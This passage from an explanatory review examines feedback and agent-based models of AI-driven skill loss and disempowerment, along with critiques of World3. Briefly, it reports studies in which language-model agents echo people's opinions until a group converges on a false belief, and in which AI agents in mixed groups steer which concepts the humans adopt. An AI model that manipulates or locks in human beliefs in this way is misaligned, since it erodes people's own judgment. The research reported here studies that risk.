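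Hayward and Roach argue that none of the methods is wrong, because they measure different things. Hayward (2022), in *The Concept of Average Loop Impact as a System-Wide Measure*, adds that a full description of a loop needs as many numbers as the loop has stocks. A single score for the loop between delegation and skill doesn't show how differently the loop can affect the two. When the woman's skill peaks, for example, the loop is pushing her skill into decline but is not changing how fast her delegation grows, because her skill is briefly constant. It is therefore safest to ask which loop dominates a specific variable.

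Eigenvalue analysis has its own weakness. Kampmann and Oliva point out that a loop's importance depends on which other loops the analyst chose to count. They also describe "phantom loops", which cancel each other out and exist only because of how the modeler wrote the equations, but can still have large elasticities.

The form of the equations affects the results even when the diagram stays the same. Without the factors s(1 − s) and p(1 − p) in Huang and Vishnoi's equations, the saddle would be in the same place, but the growth rate there would be 1.56 instead of 0.36, and deviations would double in 0.45 units of time instead of 1.9. The elasticity would hardly change, at 0.65 instead of 0.66. In this model, then, the calculation is a better guide to what share of the runaway depends on the loop than to how fast the runaway would be. Hayward and Roach know of no study that examines in general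 how the choice of equations affects a model's behaviour.

Loops That Matter also leaves out influences from outside the model. This is a serious drawback for models of disempowerment, most of which treat AI progress as an external input. If AI improves every year, people may delegate more each year even if their own skill has no effect on the decision. The loop scores would still add up to 100%, and would attribute the increase in delegation to loops that had little to do with it.

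Dominance is a property of a model, so the result that a loop takes over at time 1.7 follows from the model's equations. Those equations include a link from lost skill to more delegation, for which there is little evidence. If that link is missing in real workplaces, the loop doesn't exist there.

### What data would reveal the shift

Ordinary performance figures would not reveal it, as the woman's results show. Huang and Vishnoi propose recording the share of tasks that people delegate, how well the AI performs alone, and how well people perform on tasks they must do without it. The unaided tasks should be random, because people who choose their own may keep the easy ones. Changes in these figures between periods would then let researchers estimate the decay and the adaptation speed, and from those the boundary.

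In principle, the unaided tests give an early warning. Here is how many points of skill the woman gains in each half unit of time, on a scale of 100:

| Period | With AI | Without AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 0.5 | 1.7 | 6.9 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 1.0 | 6.2 |
| 1 to 1.5 | 0.4 | 5.4 |
| 1.5 to 2 | 0.0 | 4.6 |

Her progress slows well before her skill starts to fall. Progress also slows for people who never use AI, so slower progress is a clear warning only when there is a comparison group.

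The changes are hard to detect because they are small and test results are noisy. Suppose a skill of 0.43 means getting 43% of unaided tasks right. Between time 1.7 and time 4, her score falls to 39%. A tester would need about 2,400 tasks in each round to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop that size, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. No one person could do that many, but 100 employees could do 24 each.

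An organization could also run Ford's test on real people by holding delegation at 30% in some randomly chosen teams and letting the other teams decide for themselves. If everyone were like the woman in the example, the two groups would differ by only about three points at time 2, too few to detect without thousands of tasks. By time 5 they would differ by 16 points, and about 140 tasks per group would reveal the difference, but by then the teams that decided for themselves would be delegating 65% of their work.

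## Aggregate equations compared with simulated agents

In a real team, not everyone would be like the woman in the example. Suppose ten people start with her skill of 0.4, but five delegate 10% of their work and the other five delegate 30%. The average is 20%, below the boundary of 24%, so equations for the average person predict that everybody reaches full skill. Simulating each person separately predicts that the five who delegate 10% reach full skill and the five who delegate 30% lose all of theirs, so the team's average ends up at 0.5.

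System dynamics models usually track totals and averages in stocks. Agent-based simulations give each person or firm, called an agent, its own state and rules, run all the agents step by step, and add up the results.

| | Aggregate equations | Simulated agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inputs | Starting stocks and average rates | Every agent's starting state and rules, and who affects whom |
| Differences between people | Only by splitting a stock, for example into juniors and seniors | Each agent can be different |
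| Networks | Everyone in a stock mixes with everyone else | Agents can affect only those they are linked to |
| Chance | Usually one result for each set of inputs | A different result each time |
| Firms that go under | The number of firms falls | A particular firm closes, and its staff and customers go elsewhere |

A model of the average firm can miss bankruptcies. If half the firms in an industry make a 10% profit and half make a 6% loss, the average firm makes a 2% profit, so no firm in the model would ever close.

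### The same epidemic, modelled both ways

Equation-based and agent-based models can disagree because of their settings rather than their methods, as happened with models of a smallpox attack. One equation-based model favoured vaccinating a whole city, while some agent-based models favoured tracing and vaccinating the contacts of infected people. When its builders ran the equation-based model with the settings from one of the agent-based models, they got nearly the same results as that model.

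Rahmandad and Sterman (2008), in *Heterogeneity and Network Structure in the Dynamics of Diffusion*, avoided this problem by using the same average rates in both versions of an epidemic. Each of 200 people was susceptible, exposed, infected or removed (recovered or dead). Two were exposed at the start, and a contagious person would infect about four others if everyone else were susceptible. In the equations, anyone could meet anyone. The agent version used five networks, ranging from one that linked everybody to a ring in which people met only the five neighbours on each side. It ran 1,000 times on each network with the same contact rate for everyone, and another 1,000 times with rates that varied from person to person.

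Here are the results for a network in which a few people have very many contacts, with varying contact rates:

| | Equations | Range covering 95% of agent runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Day when the epidemic peaks | 48 | 4 to 75 |
| Share of people ill at the peak | 27% | 4% to 31.5% |
| Share infected by the end | 98% | 1% to 92% |

The peak day predicted by the equations fell within the 95% range of the agent simulations in all ten combinations. The predicted size of the peak was also within range in all but the two most clustered networks, but the final share infected was within range in only three combinations. In clustered networks, infected people keep meeting the same neighbours, so the disease may never reach everyone. It can also die out by chance before it spreads, which can't happen in the equations.

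Rahmandad and Sterman then treated the agent runs as real data and fitted the equations to them. The median R², the share of variation that a model accounts for, was above 0.985 in every combination, although the equations' assumptions were wrong in nearly all of them. The fit was close because the fitted parameters had shifted to make up for the missing network. The equations imply that each early case causes −ln(1 − F)/F others, where F is the final share infected. For an epidemic that reached 85% of people, that gives 2.2, but the true number was about 4.1. A model can therefore fit past data with the wrong parameters, and relying on it can lead to bad decisions.

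Adding feedback changed the results more than simulating individuals did. When people in the aggregate equations reduced their contacts as cases rose, the final share infected fell from 98% to 19%. Someone modelling disempowerment may similarly learn more from including how voters respond than from simulating each voter separately.

However, this epidemic model has no second stable state like the low-skill outcome in Huang and Vishnoi's model. Rahmandad and Sterman cite earlier work by Edwards and colleagues, who found that aggregate equations and simulated agents can give different results when the equations have several possible long-run states.

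### Skill and delegation, modelled both ways

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, built such a model and ran it both ways. H is human capability, D is the share of tasks people delegate, and K is the AI's capability, all on a scale from 0 to 1:

H' = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

D' = D(1 − D)[γ(K − H) + δM]

As in Huang and Vishnoi's model, skill changes by learning minus forgetting, and delegation grows when the AI is better than the person. Here α is the learning rate, β is the forgetting rate, and γ sets the rate of that growth in delegation. The constant ε = 0.01 lets someone with no skill start learning again. Social pressure, δ, also increases delegation and depends on M, the average delegation in the population. The aggregate version treats everyone as average, so M equals each person's delegation, D.

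The equations again have a high-skill and a low-skill outcome. According to Park and colleagues, the high-skill outcome remains stable until K reaches 1.

The agent version has 100 agents and runs for 200 steps. In each step, an agent delegates with probability D and forgets a little; otherwise it practises and learns a little. Small random shocks change every agent's skill and delegation, and the AI fails in 5% of steps. The learning rate is 0.05, the forgetting rate is 0.03, and γ and δ are both 0.5.

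| AI capability, K | Average human capability at the end |
| --- | --- |
| Below 0.80 | Above 0.80 |
| 0.85 | 0.594 |
| 0.90 | 0.162 |
| 0.95 | 0.045 |

The steepest fall is around 0.85, which Park and colleagues call the critical threshold. They attribute the early collapse to chance, which the equations leave out. As K rises towards 1, the high-skill outcome still exists, but its basin shrinks, so a smaller disturbance can move an agent out of it. An agent might happen to delegate for several steps in a row, lose some skill and cross the boundary. It then delegates more and more, which raises the average and puts pressure on the others.

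The averages don't show how the losses are distributed. An average of 0.594 could mean that every agent has lost some skill, or that about 60% of agents still have nearly all of theirs and the rest have almost none. The two cases would need different remedies, and a modeller can tell which one applies by looking at the individual agents.

### Is chance really the cause?

The published values seem to explain the early collapse, although chance can also cause one in a model like this. Because γ and δ are equal, an agent's delegation falls only if its skill, H, is greater than K + M. The agents start with an average skill of 0.8 and an average delegation of 10%. With K at 0.90, an agent would need a skill above 1 to start delegating less, which is impossible, so delegation rises from the first step.

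With K at 0.85, nobody can cut back once average delegation passes 15%. When the equations run without noise from the agents' starting values, average delegation passes that level by the seventh step. But Park and colleagues started the high-skill run of their equations at a skill of 0.95 and a delegation of 2%, well inside the high-skill basin. The equations and the simulated agents may produce different results mainly because they started from different values.

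This doesn't fully explain the results either. From the agents' starting point, the printed equations collapse with K at 0.79 too, where the agents reportedly keep an average above 0.80. Something must be preventing the agents' collapse, most likely a parameter called scope, the share of tasks that AI can do. Park and colleagues set it at 0.7 but leave it out of the printed equations. Their supplement also puts the threshold at about 0.85 in both versions, which contradicts the main text. It reports that the equations predict greater losses than the agents do, the opposite of what one would expect if chance were making agents collapse early.

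### What the data can support

Park and colleagues calculate each forgetting rate from a single measurement of skill loss over some period, using β = −ln(1 − loss)/time. The Polish colonoscopy study's 21% drop over 12 weeks gives 0.02 a week. If that rate continued for a year, doctors would lose about two thirds of their skill. If the loss were linear, they would lose 91%, and if the drop were a one-off lapse in attention, the loss would stay at 21%. One measurement isn't enough to distinguish these possibilities, and Park and colleagues acknowledge that such a fit has no degrees of freedom.

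Some of the measurements aren't of forgetting. The Turkish students had learned less than their classmates, and Park and colleagues count airline pilots' 38% failure rate on certain simulator tasks as a 38% loss of skill.

The main test uses mathematics scores from PISA, the OECD's international tests of 15-year-olds, for 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. The model has an R² of 0.946 across 102 scores. It uses three parameters, while the competing models use 16 or 30, and it scores best on a measure that penalizes extra parameters.

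A high R² is easy to get here, because countries differ from one another much more than they change. Suppose their averages typically differ by 50 points and each country's score varies by 12 over the years. A model that predicted each country's own average every year would then have an R² of about 0.95. Three shared parameters also can't explain why Indonesia starts far below Finland, so the model presumably takes each country's starting level from the data. That makes the comparison with competing models less impressive.

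The larger problem is that the test uses only the first equation, with the share of people on the internet as a proxy for delegation. That equation leaves out both AI capability and the feedback from skill to delegation that produces the threshold, so PISA scores can't show whether there is a threshold at 0.85.

Internet use is also a poor measure of delegation, since most of what pupils do online doesn't involve delegating mathematics. In Sweden, 97% of people were online. If that continued, Swedish pupils would eventually lose nearly all their mathematical ability under the fitted equation, although it would take centuries. Other things also changed as internet use spread. The OECD average fell by 28 points, 17 of them between 2018 and 2022, when the pandemic closed schools.

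Park and colleagues place real AI models on the scale by dividing their test scores by those of human experts, capping each ratio at 1, and averaging the ratios over a general knowledge test, a programming test, a medical licensing exam and the bar exam. This gives 0.57 for GPT-3.5, 0.86 for GPT-4 and 0.96 for GPT-4.1. A lower estimate of GPT-4's bar exam result would reduce its average to 0.83, on the other side of the threshold. These averages also use a different scale from the equations, where 1 means perfect skill. An AI gets a 1 on the general knowledge test by matching the human experts' score of 89.8%. Exams also leave out much of a lawyer's or doctor's work.

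Park and colleagues call the threshold a hypothesis. They propose testing whether skill drops suddenly as AI improves, and whether it fails to recover when people stop using AI. But their equations don't support the claim that recovery is practically impossible. Park and colleagues estimate that someone with no skill would need about 2,000 units of time without AI to reach a skill level of 0.5, but with their parameters, the first equation gives about 92, because learning speeds up as skill returns. Falling from 0.8 to 0.05 under full delegation also takes about 92 units.

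### Language models as simulated people

Agents in older simulations follow simple rules. Researchers now also use language models as agents, which can argue, persuade and respond to what others write. *Position: Predicting AI's Impact on Labor Is a Core Machine Learning Problem* (2026) describes how Chopra and colleagues simulated the people of New York City with 8.4 million agents and checked the simulation against census and labour statistics.

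*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) uses language-model agents to study one way people could lose influence over their own beliefs. An AI learns people's opinions and repeats them back, and people trust them more because they come from the AI. In one simulation, the agents started out undecided about whether Barack Obama was a good president, with an average belief of 0.5, and ended up very confident, at 0.89. In another, they converged on a false belief. Language models also played the people, so the agreement could partly reflect how the models behave.

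In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) reduced this problem by mixing language-model agents with real people. Over 40 rounds, random pairs described the same abstract shape, then saw each other's description and a similarity score. The researchers varied the share of AI agents and measured how similar the final descriptions were.

| Share of AI agents | Similarity of final descriptions |
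| --- | --- |
| 0% | 0.695 |
| 12.5% | 0.75 |
| 33.3% | 0.53 |
| 50% | 0.59 |
| 75% | 0.725 |

Groups with 12.5% AI agents and groups with 75% agreed about equally well, but on different descriptions. The groups with 12.5% settled on people's descriptions, with words such as "rabbit" and "sit", while those with 75% settled on words such as "triangle" and "asymmetrical", and all their shared concepts came from the AI agents. The agents had started with similar descriptions and changed them less than people did. A model that tracked only the amount of agreement would not show people's loss of influence.

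The effect depends on the AI model. When Chen and colleagues used a smaller model at the 33.3% level, similarity rose to 0.725 and the AI agents had less influence over the concepts. Participants also had little reason to defend their descriptions of shapes, so people might resist more when their pay or rights are at stake.

### When to use which

Aggregate equations work better for questions about feedback between large parts of society, such as wages, taxes and public services, when there is little data on individuals. They run quickly, so a modeller can test many assumptions. Simulated agents are worth the extra work when the answer depends on who is connected to whom, or on a few people or firms that are far from average. *Artificial Utopia* (2025) suggests using agents to study how power works through social networks, and system dynamics to study outside factors that reinforce or redistribute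 it.

Agent simulations can also test a measurement before anyone tries it on people. *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (2026) tests measures of reliance on AI by periodically taking the AI away from simulated agents. It does not estimate how fast real people lose skill.

Running both versions helps the modeller find out where a result comes from. If the agents are identical, all connected to each other and not subject to random shocks, the agent version should closely match the equations. If it doesn't, there is an error or an unstated assumption, such as the missing scope parameter. The modeller can then add a network, random shocks and differences between people one at a time to see which changes the result.

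Conclusions are more credible when they hold in both the aggregate equations and the agent simulation. In both of Park and colleagues' versions, people keep more skill if they must do more of their work without AI. With K at 0.90, requiring agents to do 20% of tasks without AI raises their average skill from 0.159 to 0.305. Park and colleagues describe this as preserving 92% more capability, but the agents still lose more than half their initial skill.

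## Critiques of system dynamics since World3

A result that holds in both aggregate equations and simulated agents can still be wrong if both share a mistaken assumption. The longest argument over such assumptions in system dynamics concerns World3, the model behind *The Limits to Growth*. It has gone on for over 50 years, long enough to compare the model with what happened.

### World3 and the standard run

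World3 treats the world as a single region with five linked sectors: population, capital, agriculture, non-renewable resources and pollution. *Recalibration of limits to growth* (Nebel, Kling and colleagues, 2023) describes the two reinforcing loops that drive growth in the model. A larger population has more children, who have children of their own 15 to 30 years later, and more industrial capital allows more investment in industrial capital. Limited farmland and resources hold growth back. The stock of resources has no inflow, so any use depletes it.

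In the standard run, people go on behaving as they did up to 1970. Output grows until scarce resources leave too little to invest in replacing worn-out factories. Industry then shrinks, and population falls later. With twice the resources, growth lasts longer and pollution causes the collapse instead.

World3's developers said that these runs were meant to show behaviour modes, which are general patterns such as levelling off or overshooting and collapsing. They said that the runs were not predictions and did not give exact dates or amounts. But the book said that growth would "certainly stop within the next century, at the latest" if nothing major changed. *Modelling Complexity for Policy* (2013) concludes that World3 was an illustrative model that its developers presented, and critics attacked, as if it were predictive.

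A wrong date refutes a prediction, but it is only weak evidence against a behaviour mode. But nobody could refute a claim that collapse will happen if it gives no date at all.

### Measurement without data

In 1973 the economist William Nordhaus criticized World2, Forrester's simpler forerunner of World3, in an article subtitled "Measurement Without Data". He wrote that none of the model's relationships or variables came from data or empirical studies. In an interview published in *On Growth* (Oltmans, 1974), he said the model could just as well describe an ant colony.

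His main example was population. In one of Forrester's equations, a higher standard of living makes population grow faster, but in real countries population growth tends to slow as people get richer. Forrester, Low and Mass (1974), in *The debate on World dynamics*, replied that Nordhaus had taken a single relationship, which holds everything else constant, and compared it to data in which everything else was changing too. *Why Economists Can’t Understand Complex Systems* (2018), a Resilience article by Ugo Bardi, a defender of World3, quotes this reply and reports that birth rates in the full model changed with income roughly as they had in reality.

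The reply shows that the comparison was unfair, but not that the equation was right, because the full model's birth rates also depend on several other curves that Forrester guessed.

The charge is weaker against World3. Its developers published a long technical book on their data in 1974, and in *Lethal Model 2*, Nordhaus (1992) calls the model extremely carefully documented. He also grants that they made some attempt to fit equations to data, though they did not estimate people's behaviour statistically. In *Uncertainty analysis of the Limits to Growth model*, Heath, Stappenbelt and Ros (2019) found that some parameters rested on a single source or on intuition.

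It can also be hard to tell what World3's variables measure. *Beyond the Limits*, the 1992 sequel to *The Limits to Growth*, proposed limiting industrial output to $350 per person a year. Nordhaus took this to mean total income, which would be one fifty-eighth of the average in rich countries. Dennis Meadows replied that it meant consumer goods in 1968 dollars, which would make it about one eleventh. Comparing a variable with data won't settle much when experts disagree fivefold about what it means. Modellers who invent a scale for human leverage risk the same problem.

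In an article reproduced in *Testimony of Chuck Willer* (Willer, 2023), the economist Steve Keen makes a similar charge against Nordhaus's own work, accusing him of making up numbers about climate damage. In 1991 Nordhaus classed about 87% of US output, including mining, as negligibly affected by climate change. He had data on the size of those industries but assumed that they were safe.

Lack of data is a bigger problem for the AI models than it was for World3. Governments had recorded population and production for decades by 1972, while nobody has a long data series on how well people work without AI, and generative AI came into wide use only about four years ago. *Analysing the validity and robustness of the iconic World 3 global model* (Jochaud Du Plessix, Fenet and Longaretti, 2021) points out that there is only one world to compare World3 with. By contrast, millions of people delegate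 work to AI, so researchers can run trials on the loop between delegation and skill. They can't run trials on the loops through taxes and elections, since nobody can assign countries at random to replace their workers.

### Technology that keeps improving

Nordhaus also objected that nobody in Forrester's model adapts. When resources run short, prices don't rise and firms don't recycle, so people behave like "dumb lemmings". A research group at the University of Sussex made a similar criticism of World3 in *Models of Doom* (Cole and colleagues, 1973). *From The Limits to Growth to Greenhouse Gas Emissions Pathways* (Cassen and Cointe, 2022) reports that both Nordhaus and the Sussex group found that small changes to the rate of technological progress could prevent the collapse.

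World3's authors had tested more optimistic assumptions, such as twice the resources, and the model still predicted collapse. A simple calculation shows why these tests gave such different results. It assumes that a resource would last 250 years at the present rate of use, roughly World3's assumption for 1970, and that output grows by 4% a year.

| Assumption | Years until the resource runs out |
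| --- | --- |
| No improvement | 60 |
| Twice as much of the resource | 76 |
| Use per unit of output falls by 2% a year | 90 |
| Use per unit of output falls by 4% a year | 250 |
| Use per unit of output falls by 5% a year | Never |

Doubling the resource gains only 16 years. An improvement that continues every year can do much more, because annual use shrinks if the improvement outpaces growth. In the last row, all future use adds up to only 100 times the first year's. Slower growth requires less improvement. If output grew by 1% a year, an improvement of 1.5% a year would be enough.

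The World3 team replied that they had built existing technologies into the model's relationships. They left out technologies that were not yet feasible because they were uneasy about relying on future inventions whose side effects nobody could assess. That concern is a good reason not to count on the last row, but it doesn't make zero the best estimate of future progress.

Nordhaus later worked out how much progress would be enough in a simple growth model. He assumed that labour accounts for 60% of output, capital for 20%, and land and natural resources for 10% each. Land is fixed and capital grows in step with output. If h is the rate of technical progress, n is population growth and m is the rate at which resource use declines, output per person grows at:

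g = (h − 0.2n − 0.1m)/0.8

If population grows by 1% a year and resource use falls by 0.5%, output per person rises as long as technical progress exceeds 0.25% a year. Nordhaus puts the historical rate of progress in developed countries at 1–2%. At 1%, output per person would be about two and a half times as high after a century. With no progress, it would fall by 27% over the same period.

This result holds only if labour and capital can replace natural resources without limit. If every product needs some minimum amount of a resource, and technology can't reduce that amount, output eventually has to fall. Nordhaus concedes that prices can signal such a shortage but can't prevent it, and that only evidence can settle the question, which is a much weaker claim than the one he made in 1973.

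The objection about technology often works in the opposite direction for the AI models. Better technology relieves shortages in World3, but in Huang and Vishnoi's model, better AI makes people more likely to lose their skill. Adding prices wouldn't necessarily improve the outlook either, because cheap AI leads people to delegate more, whereas expensive oil leads them to use less of it. The main exception is the pay of scarce experts, which could rise enough to attract new trainees.

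### Small changes that avert the collapse

In 1976 Vermeulen and de Jongh reported that changing three of World3's parameters by 10% each in 1975 would avert the population collapse. In one combination they tried, industry needs more capital for each unit of output, its capital wears out sooner, and people consume more of what it produces.

Such small changes matter because capital growth is the small difference between two large flows, investment and depreciation, and a modest error in either can change it a lot. In an invented example, people consume 40% of industrial output and industry reinvests 35%. Industrial capital is worth three years of output and lasts 14 years, so it grows by 0.35/3 − 1/14, or 4.5% a year. If all three parameters change by 10% as in that combination, consumption rises to 44%, which leaves 31% for investment, and growth falls to 0.31/3.3 − 1/12.6, or 1.5% a year.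 Over 50 years, capital would then double instead of growing more than ninefold.

Heath and colleagues tested whether this makes World3 useless by running the model a million times, varying its parameters at random within ranges based on the original data. The amounts were very uncertain, and the middle 90% of population estimates for 2030 spanned 3.76 billion people. But more than 95% of the runs produced curves of nearly the same shape, and runs without a collapse were rare.

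The two results are compatible, because Vermeulen and de Jongh chose changes that work together, while random errors partly cancel. If three parameters each have a typical error (standard deviation) of 10%, the chance that all three are off by at least that much in the right direction is only about 0.4%. People could also choose changes that work together, so if the real economy were as sensitive as the model, modest policies could have prevented a collapse.

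Heath and colleagues' test therefore supports the claim about behaviour modes, but only for errors in the parameters. They point out that World3 has no separate renewable resource sector, which makes a collapse almost certain. Running the model with different parameters, even a million times, can't correct for this omission because the equations stay the same.

Huang and Vishnoi's model is also sensitive to its parameters. Someone who starts with a skill of 0.5 and delegates 30% of her work ends up with full skill if the AI's skill is 0.5 and the decay is 2. If both parameters are 10% higher, the delegation boundary at her skill level falls from 33% to below 27%, so she ends up with no skill. This sensitivity is part of what the model is meant to show, since it is about tipping points. But it also means that someone near the boundary couldn't predict what would happen to her, even with good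 estimates of the parameters.

### What fifty years of data can show

*A Comparison of The Limits to Growth with Thirty Years of Reality* (Turner, 2008) found that the standard run matched history best, and a 2012 update found the same. *Update to limits to growth* (Herrington, 2021) used newer data and a later version of the model, and found that two other scenarios matched best: one with twice the resources, which ends in a collapse from pollution, and one with rapid technological progress, which ends in a milder decline.

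The thesis behind that paper, Branderhorst (2020), *Update to Limits to Growth*, reports that the data were close to all four scenarios it tested, including one in which society stabilizes. For several variables, the scenarios don't differ much until after 2020, so a few more years of data could reverse the ranking.

In the resource example, a world with 250 years' supply and one with 500 would use exactly the same amount every year until the first ran out in year 60. Even with 59 years of perfect data on use, no one could tell them apart without measuring how much was left in the ground. Heath and colleagues add that a simple exponential curve, which never turns down, would also match population and industrial output so far.

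The models of disempowerment have this problem too. Most of them predict that people will delegate more over the next few years, but they differ about what happens later. Growing use of AI would therefore be poor evidence for any of them. Tests of what people can do without AI would be better evidence, just as a survey of the resources left in the ground would be for World3.

### Did industrial output peak?

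Nebel and colleagues refitted the model by having a computer adjust 35 parameters, one after another, to bring its output closer to data on population, industry, food, pollution and other variables. By their measure, the total error was 18% lower than in the standard run. The fit improved a lot for industrial output but worsened for food, and the error for human welfare doubled. The refitted model still overshoots and collapses, with most peaks higher and a few years later than in the standard run.

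Warm (2026), in *A New Calculation of Global Trends. Are we Close to Collapse?*, ran the refitted model and found that industrial output should have slumped by 2025. The slump didn't happen. According to UNIDO, the United Nations agency for industry, manufacturing grew by 2.9% in 2024, faster than population. Gweder and Silungwe (2026), in *Global Industrial Production Picked Up in 2026Q1*, report for the International Monetary Fund that industrial production rose by 0.5% in the first quarter of 2026 and grew in every region. The second quarter was the strongest for manufacturing since 2021, according to S&P Global's *Global PMI shows sustained manufacturing growth surge, but future optimism fades* (2026). Output was still growing in July, though more slowly, according to S&P Global's *Global factory production rises in July but growth momentum cools* (2026).

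The refitted model's turning point was therefore too early. The basic scenario of the 1992 sequel also has food per person peaking too early, in 1994, and then falling by 40% over the next three decades. The average person has more food now than in 1994.

Warm blames the refit's error on pandemic data and tries a larger stock of resources, 1.55 trillion tonnes instead of 1.3 trillion. Warm chose the larger figure to match world motor vehicle production, and it moves the peak to about now. The date has moved before, and the table uses Warm's account of the earlier versions.

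| Version | Peak in industrial output |
| --- | --- |
| Standard run, 1972 | 2010 |
| Reference run in the technical book | About 2018 |
| Refit by Nebel and colleagues, 2023 | 2023 |
| Warm, 2026 | About now |

Fitting a model to output that is still growing tends to push the peak past the end of the data, so the latest peak date isn't much of a test until a few more years have passed. Warm admits that we can't yet tell from vehicle production which of three resource estimates is best. Hayes (2012) studied the model's 150 equations and was no more confident in its predictions afterward.

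The evidence above doesn't rule out a world that runs into limits later, but the attempt to date the decline has failed. Anyone who forecasts when AI will erode a skill should publish the model's parameters in advance, say what result would count as a failure, and report any failure before refitting the model.

### Values built into the scenarios

Modelers have to choose which futures to simulate. *The Limits to Growth and Cold War Political Economy* (2026) examines World3's twelve scenarios and argues that the only ones without a collapse require the whole world to stabilize population, capital and pollution together. World3 has no variables for who owns the capital or which countries hold power. The study argues that this turned limits to growth into a shared management problem, although the costs of stopping growth would be unequal.

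Leaving out ownership affects World3's conclusions about what people should do, because a poor country and a rich one might reasonably disagree about when to stop growing. It doesn't make the model's physical claims wrong, since burned coal is gone whoever owned it.

Ownership also affects the diagnosis of disempowerment, so owners and workers need separate leverage variables. The choice of scenarios can build in values too. If a modeller only compares unrestricted AI with slower AI, slowing down will look like the only way to protect people. Adding scenarios where citizens own shares in AI companies or workers can veto automation would at least let the modeller test whether other remedies work.

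### Choice, flexible curves and assumed results

Critics often call system dynamics deterministic, because the same equations and starting values usually give the same future. Marie Jahoda of the Sussex group said that World3 needed an extra variable, "man". The modellers could answer that each run shows what follows from one set of choices, and that different choices give different runs. This is true, but people inside the model still can't see a collapse coming and change the rules, so the modeller has to change them.

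Huang and Vishnoi's model is open to the same objection, since the person in it reacts to how well she and the AI perform today and does not look ahead. Caosun and Aral's decision-maker does look ahead, but adopts AI anyway. Most of these models leave out collective choices, such as a profession or an electorate changing the rules for everyone.

Critics also say that modellers can adjust their curves until a model fits any data. World3 represents many effects with curves made of points joined by straight lines, which can take almost any shape. But the model is less flexible than this suggests, since adjusting 35 parameters reduced its total error by only 18%. Each parameter affects several variables through the loops, so improving the fit for one variable can worsen it for another. The criticism is more serious for models of AI because data are scarce. With one measurement a year since 2022,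 a curve with five adjustable points would fit perfectly even if the theory behind it were wrong.

The most important criticism is that the model's structure determines the result before anyone runs it. Nordhaus compares World3's optimistic runs to a conjuror who keeps pulling dead rabbits out of a hat because "nothing but dead bunnies have been put in". If technology never improves, more resources or less pollution can only delay the decline.

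In defence of the method, every model's results follow from its assumptions, and a good model shows which assumptions matter. World3 does this reasonably well. *Validity and robustness of system dynamics global models* (Du Plessix, 2021) analysed which loops dominate each of World3's sectors and concluded that its authors had explained its behaviour correctly. In the capital and resources sector, reinvestment drives growth, and resource shortages then cause the decline. Critics can accept that explanation and still dispute the assumptions, as Nordhaus did about technology.

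The assumed structure is harder to defend in the AI models because it doesn't rest on physical limits. World3 gives its non-renewable resources no inflow because the Earth doesn't make new coal on any useful timescale. Sahoo's model gives a government's capacity no inflow either, but no law of nature stops governments from hiring and training people. AccComp's accountants also began to relearn what they had lost. A modeller who leaves out recovery therefore needs evidence that it can't happen.
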